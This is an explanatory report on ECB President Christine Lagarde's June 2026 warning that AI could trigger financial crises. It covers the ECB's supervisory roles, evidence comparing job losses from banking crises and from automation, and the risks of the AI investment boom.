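# Christine Lagarde's June 2026 warning that AI could cause a financial crisis

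## What Lagarde said in Venice

On 17 June 2026, Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank (ECB), told a symposium in Venice that artificial intelligence could cause dangerous financial crises. She said that Europe could not stop the technology even with sound regulation, and that the world needed some form of AI governance like the Cold War agreements to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) described this as the sharpest framing yet by a central bank chief of AI's risks to the financial system.

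Lagarde was a guest speaker at the 19th annual joint symposium of the COTEC foundations of Italy, Spain and Portugal, which promote innovation. The symposium was titled *Rethinking Work in the Age of AI: Transformation, Opportunities and Governance*. It took place at the Fondazione Giorgio Cini on the island of San Giorgio Maggiore, according to ItalPress' *Mattarella a Venezia per il Summit Cotec Europa, le immagini* (2026). The foundations' honorary presidents are their countries' heads of state, according to Sky TG24's *Mattarella, Re Felipe VI e Seguro oggi a Venezia per il summit* (2026): President Sergio Mattarella of Italy, King Felipe VI of Spain and President António José Seguro of Portugal. All three were due to close the event.

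Much of what the heads of state said concerned Europe's dependence on others. Felipe VI warned that if Europe came late to AI, it would have to live with other people's decisions. Mattarella said that AI differs from earlier technological revolutions because it reaches writing, analysis, design and other highly cognitive work. He considered it a problem of sovereignty that a very small number of private firms control AI. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, Mattarella to the EU* adds that he urged the EU to move from principles to decisions, and that the day also produced a trilateral memorandum on AI. In the text of his speech published by Astrid (2026), he said that no country could face the challenge alone and asked the foundations to contribute to a European response to the transformation of work. Lagarde also discussed dependence, but her main subject was the financial system.

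The press reported her speech in several wordings. The Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore ran short items in Italian and had them machine-translated into English. The Next Web quoted her in English, and the Hong Kong Economic Journal in Chinese. The accounts agree on the substance but differ in some details. Financial crises have wiped out "savings" in one version and "wealth" in another, and Europe either cannot "stop" AI or cannot "hold back" AI. The English quotations are therefore press renderings, reliable enough to show what she argued but not her exact wording.

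### The ECB's roles and the meaning of systemic risk

Lagarde has led the ECB since November 2019. She was France's finance minister when the 2008 financial crisis struck, and she ran the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 2011 to 2019, through most of the euro area's debt crisis. This experience may help to explain why she talked about financial crises when the organisers had asked about work.

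The ECB's main task is to keep prices stable. Its Governing Council sets interest rates, aiming for inflation of 2% over the medium term. AI matters to this work because it may change how much each worker produces, what firms pay and charge, and how many people have jobs.

Since 2014 the ECB has also supervised banks. It directly supervises the euro area's larger banks, classed as "significant", and oversees the national authorities that supervise the rest. Supervisors can inspect a bank, order it to fix weaknesses in its computer systems or make it hold more capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. As a last resort, they can take away its licence. A separate Supervisory Board prepares these decisions. EU law keeps them apart from monetary policy because a central bank might otherwise set interest rates to protect the banks it supervises.

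The ECB President also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole. It covers the entire EU, including countries outside the euro, and looks at insurers, investment funds and markets as well as banks. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot force anyone to follow them. Those who receive a recommendation must either act on it or explain why they have not.

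The ESRB and much of Lagarde's speech rest on two ideas, financial stability and systemic risk. Financial stability means that banks, markets and payment systems keep working through shocks. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the whole fails to serve the economy. When a bank makes bad loans and fails, the damage is usually limited to its owners. It becomes systemic when it spreads. Lenders who cannot tell which other banks hold similar loans pull their money out of all of them. Those banks sell assets to raise cash, which pushes prices down and causes losses for everyone else who holds the same assets. Banks short of capital then lend less, and firms that cannot borrow cut investment and staff. People with no connection to the first bank lose their jobs, which is how Lagarde could present financial crises as part of the subject of a symposium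 on work.

The definition also explains why checking banks one at a time is not enough. A hundred banks might each look sound to their supervisors while all relying on the same outside supplier or holding the same overpriced shares.

### The claims in the speech

Lagarde based her argument on one weakness, Europe's dependence on foreign AI. Access to the most advanced AI models had been suspended the weekend before, and she called this a reminder of Europe's "profound vulnerability", in the translation published by Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*. She said Europe relies heavily on systems from a handful of companies in one jurisdiction, and does so more each day as the systems improve and their effect on the economy grows. The English version then places the companies in "a single country within that jurisdiction", which is almost certainly wrong. She presumably meant the United States and a smaller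 area within it, such as a state or a county.

Lagarde then said, "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations," a sentence that drew much of the attention. In context, it is narrower, easier to defend and less fatalistic than it sounds on its own. "Our" regulations are Europe's, and she had just described a technology that Europe mostly buys from abroad. European law can restrict what firms sell and use in Europe, but it has much less control over what companies elsewhere choose to build. The press accounts record no argument that nobody could stop AI by any means. Nor did she conclude that Europe should give up on rules. She said Europe could prepare, so that people would benefit from AI and be protected from its dangers.

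She then turned to jobs, saying that in recent times financial crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had. 信報財經新聞's *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險*, the Hong Kong Economic Journal's account, clarifies her point by adding that the real risk is the turbulence that may follow the arrival of such a disruptive new variable, not AI itself. So on her view, a person who fears for a job because of AI should worry less about a machine that does the same work than about a crash or bank failure that AI helps to cause.

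The historical comparison isn't enough to support that conclusion, because even if crises have destroyed more jobs than machines have, AI might not disrupt the financial system. Lagarde linked the two in general terms. She said that AI systems are spreading further into the economy as they become more powerful, and that they will "reshape the financial sector from within", creating new concentrations of risk and new openings for people who want to do harm. This covers at least two dangers. Many institutions could come to depend on the same thing, which could fail without anyone attacking it, and criminals or hostile states could use AI against banks.

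She also warned of a danger from share prices and debt that would exist even if no bank used AI. In the United States, technology-related investment had passed the levels of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. Seven companies made up almost a third of the stock market, and their debts were growing. She said that when share prices and private debt rise strongly together, a financial crisis follows within two years in one case out of seven. If the boom collapsed, loans in Europe would become more expensive, confidence would weaken, and people would eventually lose jobs and savings.

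Lagarde then said that growth in private debt was contained and that "we are not seeing the emergence of such a crisis", though "the direction of travel requires attention". The headlines left this out. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Markets* includes both remarks in its text, under a headline about what Europe would suffer if optimism faded. The accounts in The Next Web and the Hong Kong Economic Journal omit them, so their readers could reasonably have thought that the head of the ECB saw a crisis coming.

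The omission matters because the statistic she cited has two conditions, and by her own account only one was met in June 2026. Share prices had risen strongly, but private debt as a whole had not, even though the large technology companies were borrowing more. She was warning about what could happen if borrowing caught up with share prices, not forecasting a crisis.

Lagarde pointed out that the ECB had already put 109 banks through a severe cyberattack scenario, and the banks had since dealt with most of the weaknesses it found. (The Next Web calls the attack AI-powered, while 信報財經新聞 describes it only as a major cyberattack.) The ECB would now write to the banks' chief executives to make sure that they were ready for attacks using AI and understood that resilience would take serious investment. Claudia Buch, the ECB's chief supervisor, later sent a letter to chief executives, Euronext reported.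 The ECB's supervisory arm is responsible for giving instructions to banks.

Lagarde's call for global AI governance was the most ambitious and least developed part of her speech. She said the world ultimately needed some form of AI governance similar to the non-proliferation agreements that had kept it safe at the height of the Cold War. She does not say in either account of the proposal which states would have to join, what they would give up, or who would check on them. By using loose phrases like "some form of" and "similar to", she committed herself to the idea that rival powers can agree on limits to a dangerous technology, but hardly to any particular treaty.

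This proposal seems to conflict with her remark that AI cannot be stopped. The conflict is smaller if she meant that Europe cannot stop it alone, because the states that produce AI might together be able to impose rules that a single buyer cannot. Governance also may not require stopping AI. The Cold War agreements aimed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and left nuclear power stations running. Lagarde could consistently believe that AI will keep advancing and that governments should restrict its most dangerous uses, though she does not seem to have said which uses those are.

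A week earlier Kristalina Georgieva, Lagarde's successor as head of the IMF, had given a similarly strong warning that "Mythos-class" AI could be used to destroy the financial system. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is unusually capable at cyberattack and cyber defence, and euro area banks had no access to it at the time. The Next Web found two things new in Lagarde's speech. She emphasised financial instability over the technology itself, and she drew a comparison with nuclear treaties, which the site called unprecedented from a sitting ECB president.

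Lagarde ended with a pledge, saying that the ECB can best serve the people of Europe by making sure the technological revolution does not turn into a financial crisis. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB* put that promise in its headline. The promise is large compared with the powers of her offices. As a supervisor, the ECB can test banks and order them to fix weaknesses. As a central bank, it can lend to sound banks that run short of cash, which may keep a panic from spreading. Through the ESRB, Lagarde can warn governments and regulators about a boom. She cannot bring down the price of American technology shares, decide who gets access to an American model, or negotiate an arms-control treaty. On those problems, the ECB can try to limit the damage in Europe but otherwise depends on persuading others.

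### How her view of AI had changed

Nineteen months before Venice, Lagarde worried that Europe would get too little out of AI. In a speech in Paris on 18 November 2024, which the ECB published, she said that AI's effect on growth was still uncertain but could be transformative, and that Europe was falling behind. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. She blamed this on a fragmented digital market and on weak capital markets that fail to get Europeans' savings to entrepreneurs. She noted that more than a third of those savings sat in cash and low-yielding deposits.

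In a speech in Frankfurt on 1 April 2025, Lagarde cited ECB research that found 23% to 29% of European workers were highly exposed to AI, meaning it could take over or change much of their work. She said this need not mean a "job apocalypse", since earlier technologies had displaced some jobs and created others (ECB, 2025). She was less sure about how fast workers could adjust. Europe protects existing jobs more than most places do, and she found it hard to see how it could move very large numbers of people between jobs without a serious backlash. Much would depend on whether firms used AI mainly to automate work or to help the people already doing it.

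In her speech in Bratislava on 24 November 2025, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), she recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. She said the same was true of AI, which was advancing remarkably fast, though its overall effect was still barely visible in the data. By 26 February 2026 she was more positive about AI's effect on output. She told a committee of the European Parliament that AI was raising productivity in the euro area and that the feared waves of redundancies had not appeared, according to Reuters' *ECB sees no wave of AI-led layoffs yet, Lagarde says* (2026).

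A week later, on 5 March, she gave the annual Global Risk Lecture of Johns Hopkins University in Bologna. Lagarde (2026), in *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty*, began with the Italian origins of the modern concept of risk. She treated technology as one source of a wider uncertainty, alongside the breakup of the world economy into rival blocs. Until then, she had usually discussed AI in terms of growth and jobs. In Venice, she went on to warn that it could cause a financial crisis.

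Lagarde reused much of her earlier material in Venice but changed the emphasis. In the Paris speech, she had treated Europe's lack of large technology companies as a drag on growth. In Venice she treated it as a vulnerability, because a continent that does not make the leading models can lose access to them. She again called for a capital markets union, a single European market in which firms can raise money from savers in any member country. In 2024 she had argued that deeper capital markets would pay for innovation, but now she presented the union as part of the protection against a crisis. Her reassurance about jobs is also consistent with the later speech, because if AI had caused no wave of layoffs by early 2026, anyone looking for how it might seriously harm employment had reason to look beyond automation.

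Lagarde also continued to make the case for using AI. At a European Parliament hearing on 28 September 2026, she warned of an AI "bubble" and of risks from company debt, but estimated that rapid and widespread adoption could raise productivity by 0.3% to 0.4% a year over a decade, as Torbidoni (2026) reported in *Lagarde mette in guardia dalla 'bolla' dell'IA*. Three days later, she opened an ESRB conference with a speech on AI and financial risk. She said that about 90% of the euro area's significant banks were already using generative AI, and that AI's growing autonomy creates danger in financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics. Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that she again asked for global cooperation.

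## Whether financial crises destroy more jobs and savings than technology

Whether financial crises have destroyed more jobs and savings than technology, as Lagarde claimed, depends first on how one counts jobs. Her concern was that people would end up without work, so a fair test is the net loss, meaning the jobs that disappear minus those that appear elsewhere. Counting every job that a machine has taken over would make her claim false. Around 1900 about four in ten American workers farmed. Fewer than two in a hundred do now, mostly because machinery and better methods let a few people grow food for everyone else. No financial crisis has removed so large a share of a country's work, but the economy created other jobs and total employment grew. Economists have measured net losses for both crises and technology, though with very different methods.

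### How a banking crisis reaches households

Banks lend mostly borrowed money, so small losses can force large cuts in lending. If a bank has €100 of loans and €5 of capital, and borrowers default on €2, it is left with €98 of loans and €3 of capital. To restore its 5% ratio of capital to loans without raising new capital, it would have to shrink its loans to €60. Banks rarely cut that far, because they can usually raise some capital and supervisors may let them operate with less for a while, but the losses still push them to lend less.

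Banks in trouble also pay more for the money they borrow. *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (Romer and Romer, 2015) defines financial distress as a rise in the "cost of credit intermediation", which is what a bank pays for funds above a safe interest rate, plus what it spends on checking and monitoring borrowers. When that cost rises, banks lend less or charge more, even if the central bank has not changed its interest rate, so a healthy firm may fail to get a loan because its bank is in trouble.

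Firms that cannot borrow put off buying machines and buildings. Some cannot pay wages while they wait for customers to pay them. They cut overtime, stop hiring and eventually lay people off. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts firms that never needed a loan. Some of these workers also stop paying their debts, which causes new losses at the banks.

House prices fall too, because fewer buyers can get a mortgage and some owners have to sell. Debt magnifies the loss for a household as it does for a bank. A family with a €200,000 house and a €120,000 mortgage owns €80,000 of it. If the price drops by 35%, to €130,000, the family's share falls to €10,000. The family has lost seven-eighths of what was probably its largest asset, even if nobody in it has lost a job.

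Finally, a financial crisis raises public debt, because tax revenue shrinks along with incomes and profits while spending on benefits and on supporting the economy goes up. Households may then lose money or services a second time, through higher taxes or spending cuts.

### What past crises have cost

The best-known measurements of crisis losses, which are also among the largest, come from Reinhart and Rogoff's *The Aftermath of Financial Crises* (2009). They studied severe banking crises, including those in Spain in 1977, the Nordic countries and Japan around 1990, six Asian economies in 1997, and Argentina in 2001, along with two older cases, Norway in 1899 and the United States in 1929. For each crisis, they measured how far each indicator fell from its peak to its lowest point, or rose from its lowest point to its peak, and averaged the results.

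| Measure | Average change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | up 7 percentage points | 4.8 years |
| Output per person | down 9.3% | 1.9 years |
| House prices, after inflation | down 35.5% | 6 years |
| Share prices, after inflation | down 55.9% | 3.4 years |
| Public debt, after inflation | up 86% | first 3 years |

Reinhart and Rogoff attribute the rise in debt mostly to the collapse in tax revenue and, in many richer countries, to spending meant to fight the recession. The cost of rescuing banks was a smaller cause.

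These averages cover famous disasters, and a single case can shift them noticeably. Unemployment in the United States rose by more than 20 percentage points after 1929. Without that case, the average rise across the other 13 crises with unemployment data would be about 6 points rather than 7.

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026), published by the IMF, uses a much wider count, listing 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. Luc Laeven is also the ECB's director-general for research. A crisis qualifies if a country's banks show serious distress, such as runs or heavy losses, and the government steps in on a large scale. This normally means using at least three of six measures, which include nationalising important banks, guaranteeing their debts and lending them very large sums. Extreme losses can qualify on their own, for instance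 if more than a fifth of all loans go bad.

For each crisis, Laeven and Valencia extend the country's earlier growth trend and add up how far output falls short of it over four years. The median shortfall is 31.75% of one year's GDP in high-income countries, an average of about 8% a year, and 10.8% in poorer countries. The median direct cost to the government is 6.7% of GDP in high-income countries and 7.5% in poorer ones.

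The output figures may overstate the damage from banking crises for two reasons. If a credit boom had pushed growth up before the crisis, the extended trend will be too steep and the shortfall too big. And, as Laeven and Valencia warn, other shocks often hit at about the same time and cause some of the loss.

Their definition also leaves out crises that governments stopped early. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day, and Credit Suisse, the second-largest bank in Switzerland, failed the same month. Neither event counts, because the authorities contained both before they spread. The figures therefore describe only crises that the authorities failed to contain, and these happen less often than banks get into trouble.

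Romer and Romer doubted that crises typically do as much harm as the earlier studies had found. They pointed out that historians who already know a deep recession followed may look harder for a crisis before it. Measuring the fall in output from peak to trough can also attribute to the crisis a decline that started earlier, and falling output can itself damage banks. Romer and Romer instead used the OECD's twice-yearly reports on its member countries, which were written without knowledge of what came next, and graded the distress described there from 0 to 15. A grade of 7 corresponds roughly to what other researchers call a systemic crisis. This method changed which episodes counted as crises as well as how large they appeared. The OECD's reports mentioned no financial distress in Spain in the late 1970s, although Spain is one of Reinhart and Rogoff's five main cases among advanced economies.

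Romer and Romer (2017), *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, found that a crisis of grade 7 on their scale of financial distress came with a 3% to 4% fall in GDP in 24 advanced countries from 1967 to 2007. Extending the data to 2012, which added the global financial crisis, raised the figure to about 6%, and Greece alone accounted for more than a percentage point of that. Romer and Romer (2019), *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises*, found a fall of just over 4% using 30 countries and data to 2017. They call this an upper bound on the damage that distress causes, because it includes any drop in output in the same half-year as the distress, and some of that drop may have caused the distress. Excluding that drop lowers the estimate to about 2%.

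The averages also hide large differences between countries. Romer and Romer's *Why Some Times Are Different* found that output fell by less than 1% after a crisis where the central bank had room to cut interest rates and the government had relatively little debt. Where neither was true, it fell by almost 10%. The damage from a future crisis in Europe would therefore depend heavily on the state of public finances at the time, which central banks do not control.

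The most relevant case for Lagarde's audience is the euro area after 2008. In an ECB occasional paper, Ramskogler and colleagues estimated that it lost almost four million jobs between the start of the crisis and early 2010. Employment recovered a little in 2011, then fell again to about three million below its pre-crisis level. Unemployment reached 11.3% in July 2012, four percentage points higher than in early 2008, according to FIRSTonline's *ECB, unemployment drama in the Eurozone*. By August 2013 it was 12.0%, or 19.2 million people, according to the ECB.

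Job losses could have been worse given how far output had dropped, but many firms kept their staff and shortened their hours instead. The ECB (2013) noted in its *Monthly Bulletin* that employers in Spain, Ireland, Greece, Estonia and Portugal relied much more on job cuts. Euro area unemployment had fallen to 6.4% by July 2026, according to *Unemployment in Euro Area*, a FocusEconomics data page.

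In a rich country, a banking crisis rarely empties people's bank accounts, because governments usually protect deposits. Laeven and Valencia find that freezes on withdrawals are rare, the recent cases being Cyprus, Ukraine, Greece and Lebanon. Lebanon's financial system lost an estimated $70 billion, more than three times the country's yearly output. Elsewhere most of the loss is in the value of houses, shares and pensions, so "wealth", the word in one of the press translations of Lagarde's claim, fits better than "savings". Part of that wealth existed only because a boom had inflated prices, and some of it comes back. But people who had to sell at the bottom, or who had borrowed to buy at the top, lost real money. No comparable measurement exists of the savings that technology has destroyed. New inventions ruin the owners of old businesses but make other owners rich, and it is hard to find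 a case outside a financial crash in which technology cut a whole country's wealth by a third.

### What technology has cost

Industrial robots are a good test because economists can count them and their purpose is to do work that people did before. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied their effect on American employment between 1990 and 2007. They divided the country into commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and used each zone's industries at the start of the period to estimate its exposure to robots. A zone with many car factories was much more exposed than one with mostly offices.

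An American industry might have bought robots because of some other problem that was also eliminating jobs, so Acemoglu and Restrepo based their measure on how quickly the same industries were adopting robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. They also checked that the exposed areas had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers, roughly the whole increase in the United States from 1993 to 2007, lowered the share of people with jobs in an average area by 0.39 percentage points. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs in local shops and services that lost customers. The national effect was smaller, at 0.2 percentage points or 3.3 jobs per robot, because robots made goods cheaper elsewhere and the profits were spread around the country. Average wages fell by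 0.42% nationally. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it relies on a model of how areas trade with one another. Both job figures count jobs gained as well as lost.

There is much less to measure for AI so far. Lane (2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, reviewed the evidence in March 2026 in *AI and the euro area economy* and found little sign of a substantial effect on euro area employment. In the ECB's survey of about 5,000 firms, using AI had made no difference to employment, and the firms that used it most intensively had tended to add staff, mainly where they used it for research and development. But in their regular conversations with the ECB, very large companies named AI as one of the main reasons they expected weak hiring even though business was improving.

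Lane cites a 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory that found no systematic rise in US unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. There were signs, though, that employers had slowed hiring of young people in exposed occupations. The Next Web reported that by July central bankers were also discussing the unusually low rate of US job creation. If AI is part of the reason, layoff counts will not show it, because they exclude people who never get a first job. High interest rates or weak demand can also slow hiring, so the slowdown alone does not show how much AI is responsible for.

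These findings come from an early stage of AI adoption. The share of euro area employees who use AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, but only 7% of firms said they used it significantly. The absence of job losses at that stage is reassuring about light use, but it is weak evidence about what will happen when firms reorganise their work around AI.

### The two losses on one scale

The euro area crisis and the spread of robots can be compared by the number of jobs lost per 1,000 workers. In August 2013, the euro area had 19.2 million unemployed people, or 12.0% of its labour force (everyone working or looking for work). That implies a labour force of about 160 million, so the crisis's loss of almost four million jobs comes to about 25 per 1,000.

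The United States added one robot per 1,000 workers, and each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs. Western Europe added 1.6 robots per 1,000 workers over the same period. If each robot had the same effect there, Western Europe lost about 5.3 jobs per 1,000 workers. On these figures, the crisis eliminated nearly five times as many jobs in the euro area in about two years as robots did in fourteen years.

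The gap is wider within the United States. The American Economic Association's *A new crisis each time* (2017) puts losses from the last crisis there at 5.5 million jobs and $648 billion. The labour force was about 154 million at the time, so roughly 36 jobs were lost per 1,000 workers, more than ten times the loss from robots.

This comparison probably overstates the jobs lost to the crisis, because world trade collapsed at the same time and some of the four million European jobs would have gone anyway. Romer and Romer's estimate of the fall in GDP drops by about half when they exclude the part that might have caused financial distress rather than resulted from it. If the job losses also halved, the crisis would account for 12.5 per 1,000, still more than twice the European figure for robots. The comparison also leaves out technologies other than robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative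 effect on employment from other information technology or ordinary machinery, so adding these would not obviously close the gap, but nobody has produced a complete total for technology.

### Whether the comparison is fair

A count of lost jobs doesn't measure how long people go without them. If a crisis eliminated 25 jobs per 1,000 workers and they returned after four years, the loss would total 100 years of work per 1,000 workers. A permanent loss of 5.3 jobs per 1,000 would reach the same total in about 19 years, well within one working life. A builder laid off in a crash may go back to building, but a welder whose trade disappears at 45 may never earn as much again.

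The evidence does not clearly show that crises do only temporary damage while technology does permanent damage, a difference that would reverse the ranking. *After the Fall* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2010) examines the decade after 15 severe crises. In the five advanced economies among them, the median unemployment rate was about 5 points higher than in the decade before. In 10 of the 15 cases, unemployment had not returned to its earlier level by the end of the decade or by the end of 2009. By contrast, Romer and Romer's 2015 study finds little lasting damage to GDP once Japan is left out. The estimates of jobs lost to robots cover the years up to 2007, so they cannot show whether those jobs later came back. Accounting for how long the losses last therefore narrows Lagarde's margin by an unknown amount.

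Crises and technology are also hard to compare because they are not always separate causes. In 1873 the American bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after putting too much money into a new railway, and a panic and a long depression followed. Economists attribute the resulting unemployment to the financial crisis, although the crisis might not have happened without the railway boom. Banking crises often start with trouble outside the financial sector, as did most of the new cases that Laeven and Valencia added in 2026. Several of those began with the fall in oil prices in late 2014, which hit countries such as Angola and Azerbaijan.

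AI could be the next such source. According to The Next Web, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, sees a risk that a collapse in AI spending would damage lending about as badly as the 2008 crisis did. If that happened, the lost jobs would be recorded as losses from a financial crisis. This weakens Lagarde's statement as a ranking of two separate dangers, but it supports her practical argument, because a technology boom does much more harm when banks and other lenders have financed it with loans that cannot be repaid.

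The most serious doubt is whether earlier technology is any guide to AI. Robots that weld, paint and lift took decades to spread, while AI can do parts of many office jobs and needs only a computer that the worker already has. Lagarde raised this doubt in her April 2025 speech, asking whether change would come faster than in past transitions. She also cited 2023 research by the International Labour Organization, which found that only about 5% of jobs in advanced economies were highly open to automation, while over 13% were more likely to change with AI's help. AI systems have become far more capable since then.

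Her claim therefore holds for recent decades. Financial crises have eliminated more jobs in rich countries within a few years than robots have, even allowing for considerable error in the estimates, and they have destroyed far more wealth. But this does not show that a crisis is a bigger threat to jobs than AI itself. The ECB estimates that 23% to 29% of European workers are highly exposed to AI. If one in ten of them lost their jobs and no new jobs replaced those lost, the loss would be 23 to 29 jobs per 1,000 workers, about the same as in the euro area after 2008.

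## The AI investment boom and the risk of a crash

AI could cause a financial crisis if its profits disappoint investors. Investors who expect large profits bid up the shares of companies that make AI or supply those that do. High share prices make it easy for these companies to raise money, and lenders with the same expectations offer them loans. The companies build data centres and order chips, so their suppliers report record profits, which seem to confirm the original hopes. If the expected profits come late or fall short, share prices drop, lenders charge more or refuse to renew loans, and companies cancel orders. Suppliers then lose the income they had planned to use to repay their own debts. The extent of the damage depends mainly on who lent the money and how much those lenders had borrowed themselves.

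According to figures Lagarde gave in Venice, seven companies make up almost a third of the American stock market. These are presumably the "Magnificent Seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. If their shares lost half their value and every other share held steady, the whole market would fall by about a sixth. Nearly a third of the money in a fund that tracks the American market goes into these seven, though buyers may think the fund spreads it over hundreds of businesses.

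Her other comparison, that technology-related investment had passed the levels of the dot-com bubble, is harder to interpret because the press accounts do not specify how she measured investment. The American economy is about three times as large in dollars as it was in 2000, so a record in dollars would be unremarkable. But Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, found that AI investment was also surging as a share of GDP. AI investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025, according to some estimates cited in *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). If the investment stopped, the economy would lose that support even if every bank were unharmed.

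*Strengthening foundations for the future*, by BIS general manager Hernández de Cos (2026), compares the AI boom with American canal building in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, the 1920s and the dot-com years. Those booms ended when investment reversed and caused recessions across the economy, according to a passage of the BIS report quoted by Fortune (2026). Romer and Romer's objection to lists of past crises applies here, because people remember the booms that collapsed better than the ones that faded. The comparison shows that a useful technology can ruin its investors, but not how often that happens.

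### Why prices can fall even if AI succeeds

A fall in share prices would not necessarily mean that AI had failed. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), an ECB blog post that gives its authors' own views, sets out two explanations for why new technologies so often bring a boom and then a slump.

One explanation for high share prices assumes that investors are rational. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth €1,000 a share and will otherwise fail. Its shares are worth about €100 today, even though it will probably fail. If investors decide that success would make the shares worth €2,000, the price doubles without any change in the odds. A young technology with an uncertain but possibly enormous payoff can therefore justify very high prices.

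At first, a failure of the technology hurts one company, and investors can protect themselves by holding shares in many others. Once the whole economy relies on the technology, a failure would hurt nearly every company at once, and holding many shares no longer helps. Investors then want a higher return to make up for the risk. A share that earns a steady €5 a year is worth €100 to someone who wants a return of 5%. If its earnings rise to €6 but investors now want 7.5%, its value falls by a fifth, to €80.

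The other explanation is that overconfident investors pay more than the likely profits justify. When they lose confidence, prices can fall even faster than if investors had been rational.

Andersson and colleagues conclude that a correction is likely on either account, but that nobody can know when it will come and prices could still end up much higher than they are now. A forecast with no date or price level is almost impossible to prove wrong, so it is little help to anyone deciding when to sell. It is more useful to supervisors, who need to know whether banks and funds could survive a fall whenever it came.

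### What "one in seven" means

Lagarde said that when share prices and private debt rise strongly together, a financial crisis follows within two years in one case out of seven. The press accounts don't cite a study for this figure. The closest published research is *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022), which examined the same combination in 42 countries between 1950 and 2016.

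They count an event as a crisis if bank shares fall more than 30% from their peak and many banks fail, or if a panic deprives banks of their short-term funding. A stock market crash alone does not count.

For each country and year, Greenwood and colleagues measured the growth in share prices and business debt over the previous three years. They class a rise in share prices as high if it is in the top third of all cases, which means a gain of more than about 30% after inflation. They class growth in business debt as high if it is in the top fifth, which means a rise of at least 9 percentage points of GDP, for example from 70% to 79%. They call the combination of the two the "red zone". They define a separate red zone for households, based on household debt and house prices.

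The table shows the share of cases in which a crisis began within one, two or three years. The two middle rows are averages of the figures Greenwood and colleagues published for smaller groups, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

| Previous three years | Crisis within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices and business debt both in the middle of their range | 4.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
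| High growth in share prices only | 2.3% | 7.8% | 12.8% |
| High growth in business debt only | 8.5% | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| High growth in both (the red zone) | 13.3% | 26.7% | 45.3% |

In ordinary times, a crisis followed within two years in about one case out of fifteen. Lagarde's figure of one in seven, for booms of the kind she described, is roughly double that.

Her figure is also only about half the red zone's two-year rate of 26.7%. The gap may come from how a strong rise is defined. If the debt condition includes the top three-fifths of cases instead of the top fifth, the two-year rate in Greenwood and colleagues' data falls to 14.1%, almost exactly one in seven. This does not establish where Lagarde's number came from, but it shows that the rate depends heavily on the definition of "strongly". Under the looser test, a country would qualify if business debt had grown by little more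 than 1 percentage point of GDP in three years. A stricter list of crises would also lower the rate. In one existing list, a crisis starts in 2.6% of country-years, against 4.0% in the list that Greenwood and colleagues mainly use.

The two-year limit also matters, because crises often take longer to arrive. The United States entered the household red zone in 2002, but its crisis didn't begin until 2007. In the business data, the crisis rate after three years is close to one in two.

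These percentages are based on limited evidence. Only about 75 country-years fall in the business red zone, and they are not independent, because a country that qualifies one year often qualifies the next and countries tend to boom together. The one-year difference between the red zone and the ordinary case could be due to chance, but the three-year difference almost certainly is not. Greenwood and colleagues found similar results when they ended the analysis before the 2008 crisis, so the pattern does not depend on that crisis.

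Lagarde acknowledged that growth in private debt was contained in June 2026, so her one-in-seven figure did not apply at that time. The row that best fits her account is the one with high growth in share prices only, where the two-year crisis rate was 7.8%, hardly more than in ordinary times. On this evidence, the rise in AI shares had not by itself made a banking crisis much more likely. A crisis was still possible with contained debt growth, since 36% of the crises in the study came without either kind of red zone in the three years before.

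### Why borrowing makes a crash worse

Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor reached a similar conclusion about debt in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), using records from 17 countries going back to 1870. They found that bubbles financed by credit were more likely to end in a financial crisis and were followed by deeper recessions and slower recoveries. Housing bubbles financed by credit were especially dangerous.

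Losses on investments made with borrowed money can spread beyond the owners. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on a data centre that turns out to be worth $50 million. The first raised all the money from shareholders. They lose $50 million, but the company has no debt to repay and can keep running the building for whatever it earns. The second raised $20 million from shareholders and borrowed $80 million. Its shareholders lose everything and its lenders lose $30 million. The company may go bankrupt, stop paying its suppliers and have to sell its equipment just when others are selling theirs.

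The total loss is the same in both cases, but lenders now bear $30 million of it, and they may have borrowed too. Banks hold little capital relative to their loans, so a bank that loses some of it has to lend less to everyone, including firms that have nothing to do with AI. The crashes of 2000 and 2008 differed mainly in who bore the losses. The American stock market lost about half its value after the dot-com bubble burst, yet the United States had only a mild recession and no banking crisis. In 2008 the losses on mortgages fell on banks and other institutions that had invested largely with borrowed money.

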